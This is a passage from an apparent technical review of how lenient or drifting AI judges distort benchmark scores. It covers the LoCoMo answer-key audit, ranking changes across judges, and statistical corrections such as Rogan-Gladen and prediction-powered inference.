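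The judges agreed much better on GPT-5.3's gain from the skills than on its level. Sonnet's score for it rose from 75.8 to 91.9 and GPT-5.5's from 59.5 to 75.7, which is about 16 points either way. But Sonnet's score without the skills is almost the same as GPT-5.5's score with them. Someone who took the "before" figure from Sonnet and the "after" figure from GPT-5.5 would find no gain at all. With the judges the other way round, the gain would be 32 points. (The Opus judge did see a larger gain, of 22.9 points, so a fixed judge doesn't guarantee agreement.)

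Evaluators sometimes have to switch judges. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long agent tasks, scored 80.39% on a run judged by Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. By July the developers could no longer use that judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same run 77.27%. The new judge checked whether files existed, while the old one had relied on the agent's claims. It was stricter even though the agent also ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

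The rival systems in that paper kept their scores from the old judge, so the developers call their own final results conservative. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but one regraded run is weak evidence for its size. Regrading the rivals would have been better.

Other benchmarks face the same problem. In April 2026, the maintainers of *DeepResearch Bench*, which tests research agents, announced that Google was about to retire their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that they would compare possible replacements before switching. A judge can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline model. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), the first version of Arena-Hard used a GPT-4 model as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4.1 by default, but its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5, so scores from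 the default settings can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, found that replacing a judge could move scores in either direction, so readers can't assume that a newer judge is stricter. It recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of answers from the same field before using it. If all the scores have moved together, an adjustment is enough. If some answers have changed rank, no single adjustment can restore the order, and the evaluator has to regrade. If the new judge can no longer tell the answers apart, the evaluator shouldn't publish its scores.

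*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses one panel of judges for each version of its leaderboard. Older models keep their old scores, labeled with the version that produced them. This stops readers from mistaking score changes caused by a new panel for progress, but they still can't compare a 2025 model with a 2026 one unless someone rescores the older model's answers.

### Old judges and new generators

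Keeping the same judge forever isn't safe either. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges, using three base models and three training methods, on the answers of weaker, mostly older models and tested them on the answers of stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one in both orders.

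All nine judges trained on weak generators' answers were less accurate on strong generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues then trained the judges on strong answers instead. This recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine judges did better on strong answers than on weak ones. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the mismatch between the answers a judge learned from and the ones it has to mark, rather than from strong answers being harder to mark.

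Most of the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, in one case by 10.2 points, so a trained judge may become less accurate as a leaderboard refreshes its questions, even if the generators stay the same.

The judges in Singh and colleagues' study only chose between two answers, so it can't show whether old judges become more lenient. Li's coding study is better evidence on that question. Singh and colleagues also tested only specially trained judges, and general models used as judges may age differently.

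The retrained judges still graded old material well. On weak answers, they scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. So an evaluator who has saved the old systems' answers can usually regrade everything with a newer judge, with little loss. An evaluator who kept only the scores has to either keep using a judge that is becoming outdated or switch to a newer one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

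### Human baselines and pass marks

Scores from an AI judge often appear next to scores marked by humans. Suppose human experts get 55% on a test marked by other humans. A model that is right 40% of the time gets 56% from the judge in the running example, so it seems to have caught up with the experts. The same judge would have given the experts about 66%. Fixed pass marks have the same problem. If the pass mark is 60%, this judge will pass a model that is right only 46% of the time.

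A strict judge makes a model look worse than human raters do. On four of six measures in *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark of website building, the judge scored outputs between 8.6 and 10.7 points lower than humans scored the same outputs.

Even within one benchmark, a judge can score some kinds of output higher than humans do and others lower. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks taken from real office work. For 24 text outputs, human raters gave an average of 0.476 and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 0.504. For 24 visual outputs, such as slides and web pages, the humans gave 0.666 and Sonnet 0.492. The humans clearly preferred the visual work, while Sonnet rated the two kinds about equally. The samples are small, but a reader comparing Sonnet's scores with human ones would need a separate correction for each kind of output.

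### When rankings survive

If a judge has the same error rates for every system, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, leniency can't change the systems' ranking, because the gap formula multiplies every gap by the same positive number. A harsh judge can also preserve the ranking, as Thakur and colleagues found with a string-matching program.

An AI judge can rank two systems in the wrong order if it accepts wrong answers from one more often than from the other. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both. If it accepts 45% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, A scores 75% and B scores 72%. When two systems are closer in accuracy, a smaller difference in how often the judge accepts their wrong answers is enough to reverse their order.

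Zhong and colleagues regraded 32 combinations of models and agent software with other judges. They advise against mixing judges on one leaderboard because less capable judges gave higher scores. Among capable judges, strong systems stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but the order in between changed from judge to judge, especially for visual work.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how much of a human ranking stays the same when AI judges replace the human voters. They had five AI judges decide again 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The comparisons covered nine systems, which form 36 pairs.

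| Judge | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 of 36 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 of 36 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 36 | 0.17 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the pair counts can be worked out from it. The small Haiku came closer to the voters than its larger relatives did, which is evidence about its taste, since voters don't always prefer the more correct answer. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, and Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite each favoured their own maker's. More data won't remove such a preference. Of 23 pairs with a clear human favourite, Luna's verdicts failed to settle on the voters' choice in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

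Requiring a second judge to agree helped only when one of the two was bad. Luna alone declared a winner in 14 of the 23 pairs and was right in seven. When Haiku had to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven were right. But Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs alone and did no better together. A reader told only that two judges agree can't tell which case applies.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) makes a similar point about Arena-Hard and other leaderboards. It checked 15 pairs of models whose order seemed predictable. The main judge confirmed the expected order for 12 pairs, but only 8 held up under every judge that assessed them. Two to seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were also too small to distinguish from chance. This uncertainty comes from the limited number of questions, so it would remain even with a perfectly consistent judge.

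Using a second judge sometimes barely changes scores or rankings. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese financial certification exams, regraded 128 answers per model with Claude Opus 5.5. No model's overall score moved by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Exam questions probably leave judges less room to disagree than open-ended requests do.

### The LoCoMo audit

LoCoMo is a set of long artificial conversations, with questions about what the speakers said. Companies that build memory systems for AI agents use it to advertise their products. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original benchmark scored answers by comparing their wording with a reference answer. The companies now use AI judges, so their scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

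penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the answer key and found 99 errors in 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo caption a red sports car. Another places "last Saturday" on a Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that got everything right would score only about 93.6% if the judge followed the key.

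The auditors then tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, using the prompt from published evaluations. For each of the 1,540 questions, they generated a wrong answer that stayed on topic but gave none of the required details. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers, but it caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. A memory system that finds the right conversation but nothing useful in it could therefore earn a lot of credit.

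From this, penfieldlabs concludes that "score differences below that threshold are not interpretable", meaning differences of less than 63 points. This doesn't follow, because the 63% is the share of one kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, not a margin of error for scores. Suppose the judge accepted 63% of every system's wrong answers and 95% of the correct ones. The reported gap between two systems would then be 32% of the true gap, so a reported lead of 10 points would mean a true lead of about 31. Even a perfect system would beat a completely useless one by only 32 points, so a 63-point threshold would dismiss every difference the benchmark could show.

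The judge can give equally accurate systems different scores if they make different kinds of errors. If two systems are both right 60% of the time, but one gives only specific wrong answers and the other only vague ones, the judge will score the first at about 61% and the second at about 82%, a false gap of 21 points. At 90% accuracy, the largest false gap is about 5 points. Real systems make both kinds of error, so the false gaps should usually be smaller, but a lead of 2 or 3 points near the top of the LoCoMo leaderboard is still very weak evidence that one system is more accurate.

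Errors in the answer key affect comparisons between systems less than absolute scores, because every system faces the same 99 questions with faulty keys. They also make some claims look odd, such as the 96.1% claimed for a system called ZeroMemory in Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026). If that figure covers the same 1,540 questions, the judge must have given credit on at least 39 of those 99. The judge may have passed correct answers that contradicted the key, or the system may have repeated the key's mistakes.

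The auditors have an interest in the outcome, since Penfield works on its own memory project. But the audit lists every error it found and includes scripts, so a sceptic can check it. *Proposal* puts forward Penfield's replacement benchmark, which would require a judge to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers.

Mem0, which sells a memory system and claims a score of 92.5% for it, doesn't mention the audit on its leaderboard page, but does name the judge as one of three main reasons LoCoMo scores differ. The other two are the model that writes the answers and any extra processing before scoring. Hebb Mind, another memory system maker, accepts on its *LoCoMo* page that the audit casts doubt on its own scores as well as Mem0's. Its headline figure is now a measure of retrieval that needs no judge.

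Hebb Mind also ran a test on real answers. It had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark the same answers with a strict prompt and with Mem0's, which accepts a list with one correct item and a date up to 14 days off. The score was 73.8% with the strict prompt and 77.9% with Mem0's. On balance, the lenient prompt therefore accepted about one in six of the answers that the strict one had rejected. This is far below 63%, presumably because real mistakes are less cleverly vague than the auditors' and because DeepSeek is a better judge than GPT-4o-mini.

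Other differences in method can matter more than this change of prompt. Mem0 had reported 65.99% for its competitor Zep, while Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* gives 75.14% for the same product and attributes the difference to Mem0's set-up. Zep also had to correct its own figure after a miscalculation. AutoMem, another maker of memory systems, found that its scoring code looked for dates in the questions instead of the answers. Fixing this raised its score on questions about time from 22.2% to 92.06%, although the memory system itself had not improved.

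### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Which model was the judge, and which version? "GPT-4o" can refer to several models, whereas "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" refers to one. The prompt matters as well, as Hebb Mind's 4-point difference shows.

2. What did the judge have to compare the answers with? A key is worth more if somebody other than its author has checked it. If there was no key, look for evidence that the judge can solve the problems itself.

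3. How many wrong answers does the judge accept, and how many correct ones does it reject? The rates should come from answers like the ones in the claim, including answers from the newest system. A correlation with human marks or a high agreement figure is no substitute.

4. Who chose the judge, and did they try others? On Tessl's benchmark, picking the kindest of the three judges would have put GPT-5.3 at 91.9, 8 points above its average. Maple recommends averaging several judges, which limits this kind of choice but won't help if they are all lenient. Maple's other suggestion, to prefer the model you develop with as the judge, invites self-preference.

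5. Did the same judge mark the earlier systems and the human baseline? If not, the claim needs a regrade before anyone can read the difference as progress. Saved answers make that possible, so it's worth checking whether the evaluator published them.

6. Would the gap survive a rerun? In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating the same Arena-Hard evaluation moved the total by only about one point, but it changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. A lead of a point may be noise, and a single impressive example is weaker evidence still.

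## Measuring and correcting inflation with a small set of trusted labels

An evaluator who knows a judge's two error rates can calculate the true score from the observed one. Measuring those rates requires a calibration set, a sample of outputs that experts have labelled correct or wrong. A couple of hundred labels are usually enough to show that a judge is very lenient. The corrected score can still be very uncertain, and a correction based on an older model's outputs can make the score less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

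### The procedure

1. Draw outputs at random from the generator you want to score. If few of them are wrong, add more wrong ones, because only wrong outputs carry information about the false positive rate (FPR).
2. Have experts label each output without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Run the judge on the same outputs, with the same prompt as in the main evaluation, and calculate its true positive rate (TPR) and FPR, each with a confidence interval.
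4. Correct the score.
5. Report the raw and corrected scores together, with both error rates and the number of labels behind them.

The correction in step 4 is the formula for the observed score, solved for *s*. Collecting the terms in *s* gives *p* = FPR + *s* × (TPR − FPR), so

*s* = (*p* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30 and reports a pass rate of 0.56. The corrected score is (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40, which is the true pass rate.

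Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. A health service that uses an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease has the same problem as an evaluator with an imperfect judge. Lee and colleagues brought the method to AI judges and added confidence intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the method to an AI classifier that decided whether pairs from different reviewers' reports on scientific papers were similar. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its count over 65,704 pairs.

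Step 1 is difficult because nobody knows which outputs are wrong before labelling them. Looking for wrong outputs among those the judge rejected makes the judge seem stricter than it is. Suppose an evaluator in the running example labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs. About 32 of the accepted ones and 95 of the rejected ones will be wrong, which gives an estimated FPR of 32 / 127, or 0.25, when the true FPR is 0.30. Weighting the two groups by their real shares (56% accepted, 44% rejected) corrects the estimate. It is simpler to label randomly drawn outputs until there are enough wrong ones.

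Lee and colleagues also work out how many wrong outputs to label. After a pilot with about ten of each kind, their rule is

wrong / correct = (1/*p* − 1) × √(FPR / FNR)

For the running example this is about 1.9, so a budget of 200 labels should cover about 132 wrong outputs and 68 correct ones.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by TPR − FPR recovers the true score, but it also magnifies every sampling error. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

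[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *s*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where *n* is the number of outputs the judge has scored, *m*₀ the number of labelled wrong outputs and *m*₁ the number of labelled correct ones. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two come from uncertainty about the error rates, and only more labels will shrink them.

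In the running example, dividing by TPR − FPR multiplies the variance by 1 / 0.65², or about 2.4. For a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.25, like many of those in the Python feedback study, TPR − FPR is 0.21, so the variance is multiplied by about 23.

Suppose the judge in the running example scores 1,000 outputs, and experts label 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30 of the wrong outputs, the interval for its false positive rate (FPR) is about 21% to 39%. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a wide interval for the corrected score, from 0.29 to 0.49. The interval around the raw score is narrower, from 0.53 to 0.59, but it misses the true score. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true scores, intervals around the corrected score contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except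 at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Sometimes it is better to leave the score uncorrected. Fiedler points out that epidemiologists have known since 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a larger typical error than the raw one. For example, if a generator is right 92.5% of the time, the lenient judge just described would inflate its score by only 2 points. With 1,000 judged outputs and 200 random labels, only about 15 of them for wrong outputs, the corrected score would typically be off by about 8 points.

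The evaluator could also ignore the judge and count how many of the labelled outputs are correct. Lee and colleagues compare this with the Rogan-Gladen correction when judging is free and unlimited. If a judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both have to be above about 85% before the correction can beat the labels alone, and near that threshold it does so only for generators that are right about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

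### Correcting the average error instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a newer method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. It skips the two error rates and measures only the judge's average error:

*s* = judge's score on the unlabelled outputs − average of (verdict − label) on the labelled ones

A verdict or label counts as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the running example, 18% of all outputs are wrong but accepted and 2% are correct but rejected, so the judge's average error is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. Subtracting this from the judge's average score of 0.56 gives 0.40 again. The same subtraction works for marks out of ten.

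A refinement called PPI++ decides from the data how much to rely on the judge:

*s* = share of labelled outputs that are correct + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled outputs − judge's score on the labelled ones)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The method gives a useless judge a λ near zero, so in large samples it is never worse than using the labels alone.

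The table compares 95% margins of error, in points, calculated from the published variance formulas. They are for a generator that is right 40% of the time, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 further outputs that only the judge has scored.

| Method | Judge with TPR 0.95, FPR 0.30 | Judge with TPR 0.96, FPR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.4 | ±26 |
| PPI | ±6.6 | ±7.7 |
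| PPI++ | ±5.5 | ±6.6 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they also show that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the most efficient estimator they derive.

However, PPI needs a labelled sample with the same mix of right and wrong outputs as the full set. If half of the labelled outputs in the running example are correct, the judge's average error on them is 0.125, and PPI returns 0.435 instead of the true 0.40. Rogan-Gladen still returns 0.40, because it estimates each of its rates from only right or only wrong outputs. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the calibration set's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%. So an evaluator who has added wrong outputs to the labelled sample should use Rogan-Gladen or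 weight the labels before using PPI.

PPI can also do poorly with very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which it sometimes did worse than classical methods, and the paper's software, evalstats, does not report judge statistics on fewer than 15 labels. With at least 15, its corrected significance tests kept their false-alarm rate under control across thousands of simulated combinations of judge bias and noise. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to search rankings, where people label individual documents but each score is for a whole query.

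### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The study of Python feedback by Jain and colleagues used labels differently, to learn the error rates of many judges at once. Experts had labelled almost 6,000 comments that six models wrote on the faulty student programs. They counted a comment as valid if it found a real problem, suggested an improvement or harmlessly explained the code, and as invalid if its suggestion was wrong or referred to code the student had not written. Fourteen models, including those six, then wrote feedback, and each judged the feedback of all fourteen.

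Most of these judges accepted nearly everything, valid or not. Choosing a judge by its general ranking would not have solved this, because even models with high Chatbot Arena ratings often had a low true negative rate.

The worst single judge misjudged one generator's accuracy by 17.6 points. A majority vote of all fourteen judges reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, partly because missing verdicts counted against the comment. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, usually because a judge had garbled the required format. After the researchers recovered most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

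The researchers did better with a veto, which marked a comment invalid whenever at least four of the fourteen judges rejected it. These judges rarely reject anything, so a few rejections are good evidence of a fault. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing verdicts hardly affected it. But no voting rule could catch the roughly one in four invalid comments that every judge accepted.

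The veto's low error also depends on the generators being accurate. The six were right between 86.5% and 95.4% of the time, so there were few wrong answers for the veto to accept. If the same rates held for a generator that is right 40% of the time, the veto would score it at about 80%. The researchers also chose the threshold of four using the same labels they used to measure the error.

Their best method treats all the scores as one system of equations. If generator *i* has accuracy *g*ᵢ, the score that judge *j* gives it should be

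*p*ᵢⱼ = *g*ᵢ × TPRⱼ + (1 − *g*ᵢ) × FPRⱼ

Fourteen generators and fourteen judges give 196 observed scores and 42 unknowns (14 accuracies and 28 error rates). A regression finds the values that best fit the scores. The scores outnumber the unknowns but don't determine them, because the same scores would result if every generator were somewhat less accurate and every judge somewhat more lenient. Without labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With expert labels for one generator, it matched the veto's, and with labels for five, it fell to 1.2 points.

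That last figure is not quite comparable with the veto's 2.8. The regression was calibrated on five of the six labelled generators and tested on the sixth, so 1.2 is the average error over six such tests, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The regression still seems better, since even its worst test had a smaller error than the best voting rule. But guessing the average accuracy of the other five generators, without using any judge, would be off by only 2.3 points on average. Using the judges' verdicts roughly halved that error, and it required labelling every comment from five generators.

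### When error rates change with the generator

The regression assumes that a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every generator, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Their tests support it only for six generators of similar accuracy on one task. In the work on mathematics and coding described earlier, judges accepted more wrong answers from stronger generators, which contradicts the assumption.

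Fiedler tested a correction when the assumption fails. Two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same exam questions, and the true gap between them was known. One version of the correction took the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as if Qwen were an older model with existing labels and Gemma a new one without any. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

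| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw scores put Gemma, the better model, 12.7 points behind. Applying Qwen's rates to both models widened the gap to about 33 points, because a correction with shared rates divides the raw gap by TPR − FPR, which was 0.38 for Qwen. An evaluator would have reported a large and statistically significant lead for the wrong model. Only PPI++ got the sign right, but it overstated Gemma's lead threefold.

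The maths result is more worrying because there was little warning. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction turned a tie into a clear defeat for Gemma.

The same thing can happen to a claim of progress. In an earlier example, a model's remaining mistakes became more persuasive, and its raw score rose from 0.56 to 0.675 although its true pass rate rose only from 40% to 45%. Correcting both scores with the old rates gives 0.40 and (0.675 − 0.30) / 0.65, or about 0.58. This makes the gain look like 18 points instead of 5, and readers are more likely to believe it because the scores are described as "corrected".

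Each new generator therefore needs some labels of its own. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each generator and reporting the difference between generators with an interval. If the difference is clearly not zero, one generator's rates can't be used for the other. If it is close to zero, sharing rates may still fail, as it did in maths, especially when the two generators are nearly equal. If TPR − FPR is very low for either generator, it is sensible to claim less, because none of the methods was reliable in that case.

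### Why a judge can at best halve the labelling

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge can save at most half of the fresh labels needed to evaluate a new generator when the judge is no better than the generator. The bound holds when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the generator's true pass rate. This condition applies to a new model that is better than any available judge, the case where people most want a cheap evaluation.

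The proof has two parts. The first shows that what matters is the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited judging, *n* labels are worth at most

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. PPI++ reaches this limit, and no other unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can beat it.

The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half. The paper gets there by checking every combination of error rates at which ρ² could be largest, but its more general theorem offers a shorter route. Turn each verdict into a calibrated probability *r*, so that answers with *r* = 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The expected squared error of such a prediction is *r*(1 − *r*). Its expected disagreement with the truth is 2*r*(1 − *r*), exactly twice as much. If the judge disagrees with the truth at least as often as the generator is wrong, its disagreement is at least 1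 − *s*, and its squared error is therefore at least (1 − *s*)/2. The variance of the truth itself is *s*(1 − *s*). The share of the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is then at least

[(1 − *s*)/2] / [*s*(1 − *s*)] = 1 / (2*s*)

This is never below one half, so a label is worth at most two labels. For a generator that is right 90% of the time, it is worth at most 1.8.

Real judges usually save fewer labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B all cut the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less, when judging models of about their own strength. Only flagship models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B exceeded a factor of two. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a judge grades by its own answers, which are right more than half the time but always wrong where the model being judged is wrong. The judge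 then accepts all of the model's wrong answers and rejects the right ones that differ from its own, so 200 labels combined with its verdicts are worth at most 225 labels alone. A judge saves nothing if its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, which is possible even if they agree with it most of the time.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge with a reliable answer key can be right far more often than the generator, so the argument for spending money on the key holds here too. Reusing old labels for a new generator also seems to avoid the limit, but this assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed. When Dorner and colleagues treated each of the 57 MMLU subjects separately, savings above a factor of two were still rare, even with a judge stronger than the generator.

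### Modelling several judges at once

Many evaluations have several judges, several generators and a few human graders who have each marked only some of the outputs. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose fitting one statistical model to all the marks:

underlying score = overall level + grader effect + generator effect + effect of this grader on this generator

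The model then converts the underlying score into a mark from 1 to 10 using estimated boundaries between marks. It is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every effect. The grader effect is how lenient a grader is in general, relative to the other graders. The last term measures whether a grader is more lenient towards one generator than another, so it can detect self-preference and show when generators should not share one correction.

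A second version treats humans and AI judges as two groups. It estimates each group's average leniency as well as each grader's own, and pulls the estimates for graders who have given few marks towards their group's average. This helps when no single expert has time to grade much.

The model can also separate consistent differences in graders' leniency from random disagreement. Only the differences in leniency can be corrected. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which is worse than chance. Agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's general leniency from the model's predictions, because the graders ranked the answers similarly but used different parts of the scale.

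The paper uses only simulated data, so it explains how to use the method but can't show how well it works with real judges. The grader effect also combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections into one number. For pass-or-fail verdicts, an evaluator could estimate the two rates separately by adding the expert's label to the model as another term.

### Error rates instead of reliability coefficients

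Some evaluators try to avoid labels by borrowing reliability coefficients from educational testing. One of these, KR-20, needs only the judge's verdicts. It measures whether someone who passes one item on a test is more likely to pass the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20 reveals almost nothing about the judge.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which elements to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts on 180. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that score is not evidence that the judge was mediocre.

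KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. If every answer contains about half the elements, passing one element barely helps predict passing another, however good the judge is. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread in answer quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Two other coefficients had a similar fault, ranging from 0.54 to 0.85 for a judge that made no errors.

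Haiku's error rates show that it was lenient. It gave credit for 10.4% of the elements missing from answers and denied credit for only 0.1% of those present, which raised the average score by almost half an element out of ten. In one case, it credited an answer about refrigerators for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

Zhu therefore recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each line of the checklist. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so an evaluator can rewrite those five before paying for a stronger judge. The rates for single lines are rough, though, because each line applied to at most 14 answers. A little under half of these lacked the element the line checks for, so each line's FPR rests on about six cases. That is enough to find a line the judge repeatedly gets wrong, but too few to correct the score line by line.

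## Checking for inflation when no stronger judge exists

Correcting a judge's score takes expert labels, which are hardest to get when the work is most advanced. Suppose a developer's newest model is at least as capable as any available judge, and an expert needs a day to check one of its outputs. Few developers can then collect the hundred or so labelled wrong outputs needed to measure the judge's false positive rate (FPR). Checks that take less work can still expose a lenient judge, although a judge that passes them may be lenient too. The simplest take an afternoon, and the most demanding require changing the task itself.

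### Blank pages and known answers

An evaluator can start by testing the judge on outputs whose correct score is obvious. A blank page, an error message or an answer to a different question should score zero, and an answer that experts have already confirmed should get nearly full marks. A few judge calls are enough to reveal a broken prompt, a judge that rejects good work, or one that gives partial credit for error messages, as GPT-5.2 Pro did when grading proofs.

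Passing this check is only weak evidence that a judge doesn't inflate scores, because real wrong answers look plausible. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, judges that weren't shown the official answers gave a sheet of those answers 95.7% of full marks, but inflated the scores of ordinary answers.

### Planting errors in correct work

A harder test is to copy correct work, put one error into each copy and see how many copies the judge accepts. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this with the work of AI agents that look up test results and order medicines in simulated patient records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies from 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The errors included acting on the wrong patient, giving ten times the right dose and skipping a required lab test. If the agent's final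 answer mentioned a changed dose, Ghafouri changed it there too, so the copy didn't contradict itself. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to catch judges that object to any change.

Six open models judged every run separately. Ghafouri's measure is the share of faulty copies a judge flags minus the share of correct originals it flags (TPR − FPR). The first share alone would have been misleading, because judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged more than half of the faulty runs but also 56% of the correct ones. When they could see the agent's actions and the records, the difference rose from about zero to 0.75.

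The errors should vary in subtlety, with a separate FPR for each level. A majority of Ghafouri's judges caught every tenfold dose error, but accepted 65% of the runs in which the agent misreported a value from the record. Of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, nine came with explanations stating that the reported value contradicted the record.

When work is marked on a scale, researchers can plant errors to match a target mark. Ospanov and colleagues had an AI model do this with proofs, then criticise and revise each one until the model had approved the same version twice in a row. Experts checked 50 of these proofs and agreed with the intended mark to within a point 83% of the time.

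The evaluator also has to check the test items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish answers that were meant to contain planted falsehoods, but none were valid test items. Most were conversational filler, with an average length of two words. Fixing the generation process raised one judge's accuracy from 0.61 to 1.00. Apparent false alarms need checking too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases where a judge had flagged an answer that had no planted error, and 22 of those answers contained another real error.

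### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

An FPR measured on planted errors applies only to planted errors. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) compared planted and natural errors in a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. Venkat and Anjali planted 480 errors in correct answers. When an error changed the database query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match.

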